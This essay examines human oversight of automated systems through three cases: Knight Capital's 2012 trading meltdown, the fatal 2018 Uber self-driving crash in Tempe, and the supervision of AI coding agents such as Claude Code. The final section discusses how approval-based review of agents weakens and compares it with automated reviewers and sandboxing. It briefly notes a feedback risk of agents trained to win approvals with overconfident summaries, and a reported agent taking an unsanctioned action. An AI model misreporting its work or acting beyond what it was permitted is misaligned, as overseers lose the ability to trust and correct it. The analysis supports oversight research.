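| 9:31 | After one minute, trading in all stocks on the exchange is 12 per cent above average. |
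| 9:33 | By the third minute, it is 116 per cent above average. |
| About 9:35 | Exchange officials phone Knight about strange price swings. Knight's traders and supervisors struggle to find out which system is at fault. |
| Time unknown | Staff remove the new code from the seven servers that have it, and Power Peg starts to run on those as well. |
| 9:58 | Trading volume peaks at six times the average. |
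| About 10:15 | The unwanted orders have stopped, and volume is close to normal. |

According to the Wall Street Journal, the exchange called several times before it decided to shut Knight off.

The router received 212 customer orders and sent out millions of child orders, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares. This averaged nearly 1,500 trades a second and about 1.9 million shares for each customer order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back. It first estimated its loss at $440 million and later, as Wagner (2012) reported, at $461.1 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the failure.

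### Why the emails did not work as alerts

The emails arrived about once a minute for an hour and a half. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in. They went to a group, so no particular person had to respond. The wording was also unhelpful, because someone who remembered that Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier might have found "Power Peg disabled" reassuring.

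In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), the engineer John Allspaw asks whether Knight's system had sent such emails before and whether the recipients trusted them. He points out that engineers constantly receive warnings that they take for normal noise. The figure of 97 emails means little without knowing how many arrived on an ordinary morning. Even an attentive reader would have noticed nothing if there were usually 90, but the first few should have been enough to delay the launch if there were usually none. The SEC's order does not establish the usual number, so it is fair to conclude, as the order does, that the emails gave Knight a "potential opportunity" to find the fault, but unfair to say that staff ignored an obvious warning.

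### What an escalation condition would have looked like

An escalation condition is a rule, agreed in advance, about when someone must pass on a warning or stop a process. Knight would have needed one with a measurable trigger, a named recipient, and authority for the recipient to halt the router before anyone had found the cause.

Before the market opened, the trigger for stopping could have been any unexplained error from the router within a week of a software change. The message would have gone to the manager in charge of the installation, who would have kept the router off the market until somebody explained the error. After the opening, the obvious trigger was that the router had traded more shares than customers had ordered. Another part of Knight's order-handling system had detected that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to the router. The SEC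 criticised Knight for not comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it.

Knight relied on people watching a monitoring program called PMON. The account in which the unwanted shares accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but PMON did not display limits, so the person watching had to know them. PMON also raised no automatic alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account held positions from several sources, so staff who saw the total rising could not quickly tell where the increase came from.

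Knight's staff had detected an anomaly, but they tried to diagnose it while the router stayed connected. According to Bloomberg, as quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *New Insights into Knight Capital Trading Snafu*, they looked through eight sets of software before finding the cause. The SEC concluded that Knight's technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Such guidance has to allow for some unnecessary halts. Suppose an unnecessary halt costs a broker $200,000 in lost business, and a necessary one prevents a loss like Knight's $460 million. Halting at every warning then saves money on average if more than one warning in 2,300 is genuine. A firm could therefore use a sensitive trigger, though not one so sensitive that staff start looking for ways around it.

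The person who halts the system also needs protection if the halt later looks excessive. In July 2015, the New York Stock Exchange stopped trading for several hours to fix a problem in its own systems. Allspaw (2019) calls this a "sacrifice decision", because the exchange accepted a certain loss of profit and reputation to avoid a possible larger harm. Its president took responsibility for the halt and praised the technical staff. An opinion article in The New York Times nevertheless called the exchange bumbling and, in effect, the halt unnecessary. Allspaw observes that critics had attacked Knight for the opposite choice. An employee who expects criticism either way will find it safer to keep investigating, unless a rule already requires her to halt the system.

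### A repair based on the wrong diagnosis

Removing the new code was a natural thing to try. The trouble had begun on the first day Knight used it, and engineers often respond to a failed update by restoring the last version that worked. As Allspaw argues, this choice is surprising only to someone who already knows how it ended.

The new code was working on seven servers, and the fault was on the eighth, which lacked it. Returning to the old software did not restore the conditions of July, when Power Peg had done no harm because nothing switched it on. Customers' orders now carried the flag that activated it, so when staff removed the new code from those seven servers, flagged orders activated Power Peg there too. If the router spread orders evenly, the share of flagged orders that reached Power Peg rose from one in eight to all of them.

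A stop button is valuable to people who do not yet understand a failure, because stopping a system, unlike repairing it, does not require a correct diagnosis. They need to know that something is badly wrong, which system to stop and what stopping it will do. Knight's staff could not locate the fault, so the safe choice might have been to disconnect far more than one router. Knight handled a tenth of American share trading, and a technician at such a firm is unlikely to do that on her own initiative.

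A halt also could not undo the trades already made. The exchange cancelled trades in only six of about 148 affected stocks, according to IEEE Spectrum's *“Technology Issue” Roils Stock Market*. Knight asked the SEC for an exemption so that it would bear fewer of the mistaken trades, but did not get one (Lincoln Daily News, 2012). Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, later said there was no good reason to spread the cost of Knight's mistakes across the market (Financial Planning's *Schapiro*). Most of the harm was therefore irreversible once each trade was made, and it grew while Knight looked for the cause.

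### The market access rule

The SEC found that Knight had broken the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the commission had adopted in November 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls "reasonably designed" to block erroneous orders and orders that would take the firm over preset financial limits, and to keep a written description of those controls. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) also requires brokers to review the controls at least once a year and their chief executives to certify that the controls comply.

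Knight had made an effort to follow the rule, and much of the required procedure existed:

| What Knight had | Why it did not help |
|---|---|
| Checks on orders before they reached the router | The fault was in the router itself |
| A cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It did not cover the 212 orders, which Knight had received before the market opened |
| A $2 million limit on the account | Exceeding it did not stop any orders |
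| Regular reviews of the controls | They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned |
| A certificate signed by the chief executive in March 2012 | It confirmed that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied |

The chief executive had not noticed the error in the certificate and believed that Knight complied, as did eight senior employees who had signed a supporting report with a similar error. Knight's initial assessment had largely consisted of listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. Staff disagreed about whether some of the firm's written procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed. Those who thought they only had to confirm existence could follow the procedures as they understood them without finding out whether any control would stop a malfunctioning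 router.

An earlier accident could have prompted a better review. In October 2011, a trading desk mistakenly used data from a weekend test to quote prices on Monday morning, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed that system and added a check of the test data to a list, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

Allspaw objects that the SEC's order compares Knight's conduct with the rules but does not explain why people acted as they did. In his view, words such as "reasonably designed" encourage regulators to judge controls by their results, so the same controls count as adequate until the day of an accident. He is right about the emails and the attempted repair, which look much worse in hindsight. His argument is weaker for the missing financial limits. The SEC had demanded those before the accident, as a reader points out in the comments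 on his article, and nobody needed to foresee the Power Peg fault to install them, because a limit on the firm's total exposure works whatever causes the excess orders.

The SEC (2013) imposed a $12 million penalty on Knight in its first case under the rule and required the firm to hire an independent consultant. Shareholders lost about 70 per cent of their stake, and other firms had to rescue Knight. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight brokerage exec leaves a year after trading meltdown* (2013) reports that Thomas Joyce, the chief executive at the time, left almost a year later, just after Knight had merged with a competitor. But the prospect of ruin had already given the firm a strong reason to prevent such a loss. Unlike some of those responsible for the Post Office prosecutions, Knight's staff had no interest in letting the error continue. They wanted to stop it, and heavier penalties would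 not have helped them recognise when to disconnect.

### Limits that act before people can

Bainbridge's argument for automatic responses to fast failures applies here. Knight's unwanted position, counting both purchases and sales, reached $6.65 billion. At an even rate, it would have grown by about $2.5 million a second and passed the account's limit almost at once. It probably grew more slowly at first, but even someone who reacted as quickly as an alert driver braking could not have kept up for long.

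Even a loose automatic limit can be useful. Knight lost about 7 cents for each dollar of its final position. At that rate, a limit that stopped the router at a $100 million position would have reduced the loss to about $7 million. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

The American rule, with its yearly certificate, still applied in 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely*. An EU regulation that Britain retained after Brexit, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), specifies the safeguards in more detail. The British text, current to February 2026, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have:

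- **Automatic blocks** on orders with unusual prices, values or volumes, on excessive numbers of messages, and on orders that threaten the firm's own risk limits.
- **An execution throttle**, which disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee switches it back on.
- **Real-time alerts** within five seconds of the event, with a process for acting on them that includes withdrawing from the market if necessary.
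- **A kill function**, with which the firm can immediately cancel any or all of its orders that have not yet led to trades.

The regulation also requires some of what Knight's emails lacked. An algorithm must be monitored by the trader in charge of it and by a risk control function that can challenge the trader and does not report to her. Firms must test their communication channels so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. They must also have a policy for using the kill function and be able to shut a system down without disrupting the market.

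Of these safeguards, the throttle fits Knight's case best, provided that it counts the orders that actually leave the router. Knight's orders continued until someone intervened, whereas a throttle stops the system automatically and keeps it off until someone decides that it is safe to restart. A cap on the size of single orders might have let every child order through, because the danger lay in their number. The kill function would have come too late for trades already made, and somebody would still have had to decide to use it.

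People still have to choose the limits, and a firm can set them so high that they never stop anything. Supervisors may not catch this everywhere. ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, issued a briefing in February because national supervisors had taken different approaches to areas such as pre-trade controls and testing. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* notes that the briefing is not binding.

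After a throttle has stopped a system, the designated employee still has to find the cause of the fault, as Knight's engineers were trying to do. If she wrongly blames the newest code, removes it and switches the router back on, the flood of orders will begin again, but the throttle should soon stop it. She can then look for another cause without the firm losing $10 million a minute.

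## The fatal Uber test-car crash in Tempe: too little time to act, and who was blamed

The operator of an Uber test car had only a few seconds to intervene, whereas Knight's staff had about 45 minutes to disconnect a failing system. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. She was supposed to watch the road and the software and take over in an emergency, but she was looking down towards where she had put her phone.

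The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. The board looks for causes and does not assign legal blame.

### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its sensors first detected Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
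|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console. |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg. The software classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switches several times between "vehicle" and "other", meaning an unknown object. |
| 2.6 | It classifies her as a bicycle and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane. |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her. |
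| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path. It recognises an emergency and begins a one-second delay before any braking. |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up. |
| 0.2 | The delay ends. The software sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the steering wheel, which disengages the software. The car is travelling at 39 mph. |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

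The software could have worked out from Herzberg's successive positions that she was crossing the road, but it discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software therefore tracked her for about four seconds before predicting that she would be in the car's path.

Uber had built in the delay, which it called "action suppression", to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The delay applied when avoiding a collision would take harder or more abrupt braking than Uber allowed the software to use. During that second, the software checked the hazard again and the operator was supposed to act, but she got no signal that the delay had begun. If the permitted braking could prevent a collision after the delay, the car braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because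 Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg. About 19 minutes earlier, Vasquez, the operator, had taken three seconds to respond to a routine alert that the software was disengaging. Nobody could have responded usefully in 0.2 seconds, so the operator had to spot the danger without help.

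### What Uber had removed

The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber switched both off whenever its software was driving, because its radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre's closed-course test with a dummy supported the result. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to set braking priorities so that both systems could run together.

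Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one operator watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. A second operator would have made it harder for the driver to watch television. The NTSB also regarded the second operator as another chance to notice a hazard and a reminder to the driver of her duties.

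Arizona's rules did not require Uber to replace these safeguards. Under an order the governor signed 17 days before the crash, a company testing an empty car had to state in writing that the car could reach a low-risk condition, such as a complete stop, if its driving system failed. A company with a person in the car did not have to submit anything. Arizona thus accepted a person in the car in place of that statement, without checking whether the person could do the job.

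### Could an attentive driver have avoided the crash?

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact. When the radar first detected her, the car was coming out of a curve, where even careful drivers tend to look only at their own lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet away, just as Herzberg entered the neighbouring lane. The investigators estimated that the driver would have had between two and four seconds to start responding, depending on when she first saw Herzberg.

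The lower estimate looks cautious, because the car could stop from that speed in roughly 70 feet with full braking. A driver who noticed Herzberg at the start of the straight could have waited about 2.6 seconds before braking and still stopped in time. Slowing down would also have given Herzberg more time to get out of the way.

The widely broadcast video gave a different impression, because Herzberg appears out of the dark only about two seconds before the collision. Investigators who visited the site at night found that people could see much further than the camera. In a police test, an officer driving the same car saw a colleague in dark clothing when the car was 637 feet from the crash site. The officer was driving at only 5 mph and knew someone would be there, so 637 feet is an upper limit. Even so, a driver who saw Herzberg from less than half that distance could have avoided the crash.

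### Could a person stay attentive in that job?

The NTSB was much less favourable to Uber on this question. It summarised decades of research on whether people can monitor automation for failures by writing that "humans are very poor at this task". It attributed Vasquez's distraction to automation complacency, which means monitoring a system too little because it seldom fails. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The board found that Uber had neither adequately recognised the risk of complacency nor taken effective measures against it.

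Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction before the crash. Records from a streaming service showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the console, once for 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

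The television programme was already playing when the car reached public roads, so complacency built up over months is a more plausible explanation for the operator's inattention than the fading of attention during a dull drive, as in the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited. Although she still chose to watch the programme, 73 uneventful trips may have made it seem harmless.

Uber had reason to expect that operators would use their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The true number may have been higher, because Uber usually checked the cameras inside its cars only after someone reported a problem. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings, and she received a reward for good performance in late 2017. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice-chairman, thought Uber's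 management had also been complacent, because it had removed the second operator from its cars when the tests seemed to be going well.

When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it limited time at the wheel to four hours per shift and restored the second operator. If two people each look away 34 per cent of the time, at unrelated moments, both are looking away only 12 per cent of the time. A new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to the driver's supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. The cars drove no faster than 25 mph, a speed from which full braking would stop them in about 23 feet. These changes made it more realistic to expect the self-control that Sterz and colleagues require of an overseer, and made lapses less dangerous.

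### One criminal conviction

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, which drugs may have influenced.

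The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the criminal case to another Arizona county to avoid a conflict of interest. Polk (2019), that county's chief prosecutor, found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, but her letter gave no reasons. She returned the case for further review and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

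Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried a prison sentence of at least a year, according to ABC15. On 28 July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Under the plea agreement, the offence could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

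Uber did settle with Herzberg's family and close its Arizona testing programme (Fortune, 2019). But a settlement does not require a company to explain in open court why it switched off the emergency braking or left one person to monitor the car.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may blame a human operator for an automated system's behaviour even though the operator had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

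The way organisations define a system's proper functioning can direct blame towards the operator in advance, so Elish's concept covers more than the search for a scapegoat. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. Under certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the failure can officially be attributed only to the pilot.

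Uber's design had a similar effect. The software reported no fault during the trip and, as its designers intended, delayed braking and relied on the operator. Elish also observes that people tend to blame operators soon after a highly publicised accident, before investigators have examined the system. Within days of the Tempe crash, the local police chief told a newspaper that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. The first official findings about the software came two months later.

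One reply is that Vasquez neglected a clear duty. Uber banned phones at the wheel, and its three-week training included exercises with dummies that crossed the road like jaywalking pedestrians. She had working brakes and a clear view. She could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road, whereas the Air France pilots faced a confusing emergency. On this view, her control was limited but still enough to make her responsible for not using it.

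That reply justifies blaming Vasquez but does not excuse Uber. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash, and Volvo's emergency braking might have prevented it too. Each failure mattered because the other safeguard was also missing. The idea of a moral crumple zone is more useful as a warning that Vasquez's obvious misconduct made it easier to overlook decisions by people with far more control over the tests, and it is misleading if it suggests that she was innocent. Polk gave no reasons, so we cannot tell whether the law left her no case against Uber or whether she gave those decisions too little weight.

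### How responsible overseers feel

The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues gave participants between one and six actions to choose from. It also tested whether people without a real choice hold anyone else responsible for a crash. In the last flight, every action led to a crash, so all participants had experienced one before they rated who was responsible.

People with only one option felt less responsible than the others, but ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups. Ratings of the AI system's responsibility differed only between people with one option and people with six, although the paper's abstract reports no change. A company that gives its overseers no real choice may therefore make them feel less responsible without leading anyone to hold the system's designers more responsible.

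Unlike Vasquez in Tempe, participants in the experiment stayed engaged and heard a warning ten seconds before they had to choose, so the study is weak evidence about people who monitor an uneventful process for hours. Vasquez had a real choice but no useful warning. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require a human overseer at all if safety improves only once that person has no meaningful choice. A similar doubt applies to a car that must brake within two seconds, because even an overseer who has a choice may not have time to make it.

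### Negligence and the limits of attention

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that negligence law may hold overseers to a standard that people cannot meet. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that results in harm. To decide what is reasonable, American courts often use the Learned Hand formula, under which someone who omits a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

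The formula works well for a precaution with a price, such as a guard rail, but less well for constant vigilance over a system that nearly always works, which people cannot provide simply by trying harder. Htin warns that a rule demanding such vigilance in effect makes a breach inevitable. Courts may then infer from an accident that the overseer must have been careless, making her the "liability sponge" that critics of the AI Act fear.

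Htin uses Vasquez as an example of attention that declines during passive monitoring, but her case does not fit the argument well. Putting a phone away takes almost no effort, so her failure to do so would be negligent under the formula. A better example would be an operator who followed every rule and whose mind wandered for four seconds in the third hour of a shift. Vasquez's case also differs because she faced a criminal charge, for which prosecutors generally have to prove more than ordinary carelessness.

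When an attentive operator has a brief lapse, it makes more sense to apply the formula to her employer. Uber kept 40 test cars in Tempe. Suppose cameras that monitor drivers' attention cost $2,000 per car each year, or $80,000 in total, and reduce the fleet's yearly chance of a fatal crash from 2 to 1 per cent. If a court values the loss from such a crash at $10 million, the cameras prevent an expected loss of $100,000 a year. That is more than they cost, so the company is negligent if it doesn't install them.

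Htin would make such duties explicit. Organisations that use AI would have to design the overseer's job around human abilities and train her for failures as well as normal operation. Developers would have to show that people can oversee their systems. Both organisations and developers would have to monitor the systems in use and report failures. If an AI system caused unexplained harm, courts would presume the developer was negligent unless it showed that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard.

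The presumption would help victims who cannot find out how a system failed. But a developer might rebut it with thorough records of a poor safety process, which would bring back procedural accountability in another form. Courts could reduce this risk by also asking for results, such as how often operators noticed simulated hazards during ordinary shifts.

### Supervision without a safety driver

When the NTSB reported on the crash in 2019, Waymo was the only company with a Californian permit to test cars with nobody inside, and such permits required continuous remote monitoring. In 2026, Waymo carries paying passengers without a safety driver. Its remote staff can advise the car when it is unclear how to proceed, for example at a blocked road, but the software does the driving and must brake in an emergency by itself. The staff still need good information, but they have time to use it if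 the car can wait safely for their answer.

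## Supervising AI agents: approval when the work outruns the reviewer

Like Waymo's remote staff, people who oversee AI agents that write software rarely have to react within seconds, but the amount of work makes it hard to review. An agent takes many actions on its own to complete a task, such as editing files or running programs, and in one afternoon it may take more than anyone could judge individually.

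### How a coding agent asks permission

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked by default for approval before every file change and every command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It could read and search files without asking. The user saw each proposed edit or command and could approve it, refuse it, or tell the agent to stop asking about commands of that kind.

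Suppose a programmer at the benefits office asks such an agent to fix the error that makes the program treat two weeks' wages as one week's. The agent finds the function that converts wages into weekly income and asks to change it. It then asks to run the existing tests, edit another file that uses the function, and install a missing software package. Finally, it asks to run a script that recalculates last month's payments. For this last request, the programmer sees a command of three or four words. A settings file that is not on her screen determines whether the script will change a test copy of the database or the real payments.

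To judge that request properly, she would have to open the settings file, which might take two minutes. If the agent makes 60 requests and each needs two minutes, the review takes two hours, and she might have fixed the error herself in that time. If she lets the agent work without asking, she can object only at the end, after 14 files have changed and the script has run.

Many users prefer not to be asked for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let the agent run practically any command without approval, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. Many programmers may therefore not be approving every command, even if their employer believes they are.

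### How users supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models. People with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop. The typical turn lasted 45 seconds, but the threshold for the longest 0.1 per cent of turns rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

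Anthropic interprets these figures as a change of strategy, with experienced users no longer approving each action but watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but more frequent interruptions aren't good evidence of vigilance, because users who approve every action can stop the agent by refusing and so have less need to interrupt. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), followed by complaints that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). The study did not count the errors that users failed to interrupt.

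The agent also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This escalation does not depend on the user's attention, but it works only when the agent recognizes its own uncertainty. An agent at the benefits office might ask whether overtime counts as income, but it will not ask about a pay pattern it has wrongly assumed nobody has. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

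Humans were less often involved in complex work. When agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models worked on the simplest tasks, 87 per cent of their actions had some form of human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on highly complex tasks. These figures are rough, because an AI model classified the actions and Anthropic could not see whether anyone reviewed the results later.

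### What a 97 per cent approval rate can show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. In August 2026, the company put the figure at 97 per cent. Such a rate alone does not prove that users approve without reading, because nearly all the requests may have been harmless. The same caution applies to the Spanish police officers who followed a risk score in 95 per cent of cases.

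Anthropic also found that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented before starting work. People can evidently disagree with the agent when they understand what it proposes. But the gap between 3 and 39 per cent does not measure attention, since a user may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach.

To find out whether people noticed danger, the company planted it. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, though approving it did no harm. The company also ran the same commands past an automated reviewer, an AI model that decides whether an action may go ahead. The published totals imply these results:

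| | Automated reviewer blocked the command | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the commands and the automated reviewer caught 89 per cent. Requiring approval from both would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the 937 the automated reviewer caught alone.

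Testers caught about 17 per cent of the planted commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people. The drop may reflect fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The experiment also took place in a test environment, where the testers had no data of their own to lose. The programmer at the benefits office might be more careful with a database used to pay people's rent. Anthropic was testing its own product, which is another reason to replicate the experiment.

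On 14 August, Anthropic began making the automated reviewer the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Most users on those plans will therefore no longer see an approval request for each action unless they choose to.

### Tasks that take a skilled person several days

The amount of work that a user can hand over at once is growing quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The tests measure a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The time horizon had been about an hour in March 2025 and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

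The growth rate of the time horizon is more certain than its exact length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation he tried. But a systematic error in the estimates of how long the tasks take people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a horizon of 27 hours, that means a range of 12 to 62 hours, and even 12 hours is longer than a working day.

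Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a 27-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the task, and that a success rate of 50 per cent is lower than many organisations require. The figure does not mean that someone can safely leave an agent alone for 27 hours. A programmer who assigns ten tasks of that difficulty can expect about five failures. Some will be obvious because the program does not run, but she has to find the others among results that look finished.

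A reviewer also needs to know how often an agent fails and on which kinds of task it tends to fail, because some results warrant more suspicion than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents succeeded at 46 per cent of its research tasks lasting two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. In a breakdown by type of work, they succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

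When an agent works unattended, a person reviews its work afterward. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer describes an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone can review before adding them to a program. He could still reject all three in the morning, but any other action the agent had taken overnight, such as sending a message, would already have taken effect.

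### How overseeing agents may weaken the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents makes people worse at it. Users take shortcuts because they have to do their own work while judging whether each of the agent's actions is safe, and the information they need is spread across plans, commands, intermediate results and lengthy descriptions of the agent's reasoning. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. As developers write less of the code, they also become less familiar with what they have to review and find it harder to fix even simple problems.

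Training could weaken review further. If the company that makes an agent counts approvals as evidence of good work and trains the next version to get more of them, that version may produce more confident summaries, because a tired user approves a short, confident summary more readily than a long one that lists doubts. Users would then have even less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a risk but have not measured it.

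They propose six groups of remedies, which the benefits office could apply as follows:

| Remedy | What the benefits office could do |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Have the programmer write down which payments should change before she sees the agent's solution |
| Decision design | Let the agent edit code freely, group related edits for review, and require approval before it touches real payments |
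| Behavioural monitoring | Plant known errors in the agent's work and check whether she finds them |
| Training and exercises | Have her regularly fix errors without the agent |
| Workload and scheduling | Limit the length of review sessions and rotate people between tasks |
| Role design | Give the review to someone competent who does not benefit from a quick approval |

Several of these remedies would work even if the programmer did not notice her attention slipping. A missed planted error, for instance, could trigger a break or retraining. But monitoring employees this closely is workplace surveillance, and managers might use the results in pay decisions. Mitchell and colleagues recognise this and warn that people may learn to satisfy the measure without improving their reviews. Early evidence also suggests that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

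Nobody yet knows how much these measures would help in combination. Writing down a judgement first did not make doctors more accurate in the heart-sound experiment, and the colonoscopy studies leave it unclear whether working with AI causes a lasting loss of skill. For programmers, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on research into working habits and on developers' own accounts of boredom and distance from their code. This evidence makes the concern credible, but it does not show how much understanding a programmer loses in a year or how many more errors she misses as a result. Tests like those Lin and colleagues propose, in which engineers diagnose planted bugs unaided, could measure both.

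Critics may reply that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the work continues. Experienced users interrupt agents more often, which suggests that people do adapt their habits, but this does not show whether those habits catch more errors.

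### Limiting the damage instead of reading everything

A programmer does not have to understand every action if the agent can do little harm. The benefits office could give the agent a copy of the database and no password for the real one. Nobody would then have to judge whether the recalculation script was safe, because the script could not reach anyone's payments. This safeguard is much more dependable than the permission request, and the programmer can set it up before she is tired. However, Anthropic notes that isolated environments need extra configuration for each new capability and that tasks requiring network access break the isolation.

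The office can also make actions reversible. Programmers normally use version control, which stores earlier versions of each file, so they can undo an agent's edits after examining them. Anthropic's February study found that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. At that rate, a task with 500 actions would include about four irreversible ones. The programmer could spend ten minutes on each of those four and still finish sooner than if she spent ten seconds on each of the 500.

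*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes roughly this approach. It accepts that people cannot approve every step of a long task and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, with fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable. Review at such points can be effective, as in a case the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026, in which a human reviewer stopped an agent's unsanctioned action.

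The average of 0.8 per cent will not apply to every office. Nearly half of the actions in the study came from software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo, while an agent that writes to claimants might take an irreversible step every few minutes. Restoring the old wage formula would also not undo an eviction that the new one had caused. And a good record on routine actions is weak evidence of how rare ones will go. Uber's operator in Tempe had completed 73 uneventful trips before the crash.

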